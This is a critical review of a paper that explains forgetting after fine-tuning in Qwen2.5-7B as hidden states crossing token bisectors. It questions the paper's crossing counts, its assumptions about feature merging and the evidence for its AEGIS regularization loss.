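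When k's logit exceeds y's, the hidden state has left y's cell, but it enters k's cell only if no third token has a higher logit. The paper omits this condition. Full fine-tuning also changes W, which moves the boundaries between cells.

The paper also derives a threshold for the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. If the divergence is below this threshold, the top token should stay the same. The threshold relies on the Fisher approximation, so it is less certain than the exact one from Pinsker's inequality.

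The merging of features is an assumption about trained models, based on the superposition hypothesis that a model stores many more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Earlier work on small artificial networks found that features which always occur together can collapse into one direction. The paper argues that fine-tuning has the same effect in a language model, because one shared direction interferes less with other features than two would.

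To connect features with weights, the paper also assumes that each layer behaves almost linearly and that its weights can be rewritten with exactly one row per feature. It calls this the Virtual Sparse Weight Hypothesis and describes it as an idealization. Its analysis of the fine-tuned models counts crossings and compares losses but does not measure whether any features merged.

The crossings come from Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned separately on three tasks: GSM8K, the programming set CodeAlpaca, and RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. At each position in a collection of other benchmarks, the researchers counted how many of the top half of competing tokens had a higher logit than the correct token. The table gives the totals in millions. The original model had 18.6 million.

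| Fine-tuning task | Crossings afterwards | New | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 16.7 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| GSM8K | 4.4 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| CodeAlpaca | 5.9 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

The totals fell after fine-tuning, and more crossings disappeared than appeared. We would expect the opposite if fine-tuning had made the model worse overall. One likely reason is that the fine-tuning data also included general examples, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of narrow training.

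The columns also do not add up. For GSM8K, adding the new crossings to 18.6 million and subtracting the recovered ones gives 15.1 million instead of 4.4 million. The counts may cover different sets of competitors, but the paper does not explain the difference.

Even correct totals would be a poor measure of how many hidden states left their cells, because the number of crossings at a position is the number of counted competitors ranked above the correct token. If the correct token falls from 2,000th to 3,000th place, the total rises by a thousand, although the model's top token may not have changed. A fall from first to second place changes the prediction but adds only one crossing.

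The strongest support for the account comes from an intervention. The paper proposes adding a loss, AEGIS, that compares the fine-tuned model with the original on general examples. For each competing token, it divides the distance from the hidden state to the bisector between that token and the correct one by the length of the hidden state. It penalizes large changes in this ratio and any crossing of the bisector.

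AEGIS reduced the number of new crossings by 26% to 35% compared with the average of the other methods. Average accuracy on 44 general benchmarks rose from 66.7% to 67.8% after training on RTE, from 66.8% to 68.3% after GSM8K and from 60.8% to 66.7% after CodeAlpaca. The paper reports only that variation between random seeds was below 0.03. If that refers to accuracy, the variation could be almost three percentage points, so the two smaller gains could be due to chance.

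These results suggest that keeping hidden states on the right side of their bisectors helps preserve a model's other skills. They do not show that merged features caused the crossings, because a loss that keeps a model close to its original behaviour could help regardless of what caused them.
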